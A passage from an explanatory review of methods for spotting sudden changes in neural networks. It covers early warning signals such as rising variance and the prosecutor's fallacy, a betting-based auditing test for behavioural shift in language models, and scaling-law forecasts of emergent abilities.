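Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, found the same problem with a different signal, which measures how evenly a network's internal activity varies across all available directions, from 0 (one direction only) to 1 (all directions equally). In all ten transformer runs, the measure fell below about 0.61 before grokking, on average 1,020 steps earlier. But it also collapsed in simpler networks that never grokked. The threshold for a different task was 0.655, so someone monitoring a new task wouldn't know in advance which threshold to use.

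### Rising variance and slower recovery

Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for warning signs that don't require knowing a specific precursor. Their best-known method uses critical slowing down, one of the catastrophe flags. Suppose random noise keeps disturbing a system with a stable state, and a share r of any deviation from that state remains after each time step. Near a tipping point like the one in the cusp model, the pull back toward the stable state weakens, so r approaches 1.

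| Share of a deviation left after one step (r) | Steps for a deviation to halve | Variance, relative to the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50 |

The variance is 1/(1 − r²) times that of the noise, and r is also the correlation between neighbouring measurements (autocorrelation). Rising variance and autocorrelation could therefore warn of a tipping point before the average changes much.

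Researchers often tested these signals on historical records of systems that had collapsed. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, showed why this can mislead. They simulated an animal population that normally stays near a stable size but dies out if it falls below a threshold. They held conditions constant, so no tipping point was approaching, but 266 of the simulated populations collapsed by chance. Before these collapses, variance and autocorrelation were more likely to rise than in a random sample of simulations.

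The selection of cases caused this result. A population that crosses the threshold by chance usually does so through a quick run of losses, and a run of steps in the same direction raises both measures. The rise therefore does not show that the population had become less stable. Boettiger and Hastings compare the mistake to that of a prosecutor who argues that a defendant must be guilty because the evidence would be unlikely if the defendant were innocent.

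Studying only the systems that changed also hides false alarms. Suppose 20 of 1,000 training runs contain a sudden change, and a signal appears before the change in 18 of them and also appears in 98 of the other 980. A researcher who examines only the 20 will conclude that the signal works 90 per cent of the time. But only 16 per cent of the 116 runs with the signal contain a sudden change. Boettiger and Hastings note that replicated experiments avoid the selection problem because they include every case.

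A transition may also be near when no warning signal appears. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, show that in a system with many dimensions, stable movement in other directions can hide the signal until just before the tipping point. A neural network has far more dimensions than anyone monitors. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) notes that variance sometimes fails to rise before a tipping point and sometimes rises for unrelated reasons. If some abilities appear when a network happens to find the right attention pattern, as Baherwani and colleagues suggest, those changes may resemble the chance collapses and show no slowing down beforehand.

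### Testing for a shift while data arrive

A more modest goal is to detect a change soon after it happens, but repeated checking creates false alarms. If a researcher applies an ordinary 5 per cent test at ten evenly spaced points as data arrive, and stops at the first significant result, the false-alarm rate is about 19 per cent.

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, solve this by treating evidence as winnings from a series of bets. They give the same prompt to a baseline model and the current model, then score both answers, for example for toxicity. A small neural network, φ, learns from earlier prompts which scores distinguish the two models. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1, which each new prompt multiplies by

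S = (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε.

Here b and b′ are the scores of the baseline and current models, and ε is the tolerance, the largest change the researcher is willing to ignore. The test reports a shift if the wealth reaches 20.

If ε is zero and the models behave identically, φ(b) and φ(b′) have the same average, so S averages 1 and the bets are fair. Someone who starts a fair game with 1 and can't go into debt has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The false-alarm rate is therefore at most 5 per cent, even if the researcher checks after every prompt and stops whenever they like.

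The tolerance makes every bet slightly unfavourable. Suppose φ(b) exceeds φ(b′) by 0.1 on every prompt. With no tolerance, the wealth grows by 10 per cent with each prompt and passes 20 after 32 prompts. With ε = 0.05, passing 20 takes 67 prompts. With ε = 0.1, the wealth shrinks and the test never detects a shift.

Richter and colleagues set the tolerance, ε, by measuring changes they considered harmless. In one test, they used the difference between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings, which gave an ε of 0.0038. In another, which compared translation quality between two models, they set ε to the difference made by adding examples to the prompt. The test then detected the better translator in nearly every repeat after 100 samples. With ε set to zero, the test also detected models whose safety training the researchers had removed. It detected even the least changed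 of these almost 80 per cent of the time, with a false-alarm rate below 5 per cent.

The test needs a reliable way to score the behaviour, and it can miss changes that appear only on rare prompts. It also can't distinguish a sudden change from slow drift from the baseline, which will eventually exceed the tolerance too. A researcher could compare neighbouring checkpoints instead, but the 5 per cent guarantee applies to each comparison separately. The 153 neighbouring pairs in a PolyPythias run could produce up to about eight false alarms on average, so the threshold would have to be higher.

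### Forecasts across model size

Researchers can also use small models to forecast how large ones will perform. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, included a registered test of such forecasts. They published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and tested them on 20 models released between then and 1 September, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

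The formula for unscrambling words was

log-odds of a correct answer = 2.00 × log₁₀(C) − 6.11,

where C is the training compute that a Llama 2 model would need to match the new model's general ability. With this slope, accuracy takes about a 160-fold increase in C to climb from 10 to 90 per cent. For three-digit subtraction, the slope was 5.50, so the same climb takes only about a sixfold increase. Both tasks were on Wei and colleagues' list of emergent abilities, yet one curve is far steeper than the other.

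The registered formulas predicted the new models' scores on these tasks well. Forecasts for school mathematics problems were also reasonable, except when models answered without step-by-step reasoning. Those forecasts were "a bit off", though still better than forecasts from raw compute. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto registered the formulas but did not register a maximum error, so whether a forecast succeeded is partly a matter of judgement. The formulas also require the new model's scores on simpler benchmarks, so they can predict how a finished model will do on a harder test, but a developer who wanted a forecast before training would first have to predict those scores.

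Forecasting from small models is hardest when they all score close to zero, because there is no trend to extend. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, get round this by giving the models part of the solution. They found that more help has much the same effect as more training compute, so they fitted one S-curve to both. As a simplified example with invented constants, suppose that

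log-odds = 2C + 6H − 46,

where C is the base-10 logarithm of training compute and H is the share of the solution in the prompt. At C = 20, a model scores 0.2 per cent with no hint, 5 per cent with half the solution and 50 per cent with all of it. These results reveal how far the small model is from success, and the formula predicts that a model with 1,000 times as much compute will score 50 per cent without a hint.

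In one family of models, this method predicted the accuracy of a model trained with 10²³ operations from models trained with at most 10²⁰. The larger model solved 25.9 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems, and the forecast was within 3 percentage points of that. A standard curve fitted to the same small models missed by 13 points. Across several families and benchmarks, hints reduced the median forecast error from 21 points to 4.3.

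These are strong results, but they were not advance predictions because the larger models already existed. Van Adrichem and colleagues also leave out of their main results the cases in which every model in a family scored zero without hints, which they consider trivial to predict and report in an appendix. Those cases are the equivalent of negative runs, and a safety team would want to know how often the method predicts an ability that then fails to appear. The most accurate forecast also used hints from a stronger model, and a developer may not have a model stronger than its most capable one.

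A forecasting method can have a low average error and still miss a sudden change. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to extend accuracy curves and reports a mean error of 1.99 percentage points across 66 tasks, compared with 3.56 for standard S-curves. But a method that was off by 1 point on 65 tasks and missed a 60-point jump on the last would have a mean error of about 1.9 points. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found that most of the tasks it examined had no predictable trend, and that sudden breakthroughs were among the common irregularities. Forecasters should therefore report the error for each task and score sudden changes separately.

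The order in which abilities appear may be easier to predict than their timing. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) used absolute thresholds and found a fairly consistent order across models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, even when their training data differed. If one ability reliably appears before a dangerous one, it could serve as a warning even if no one understands the internal mechanism. Researchers would still have to measure how far in advance it appears, and how often it appears in models that never develop the dangerous ability.
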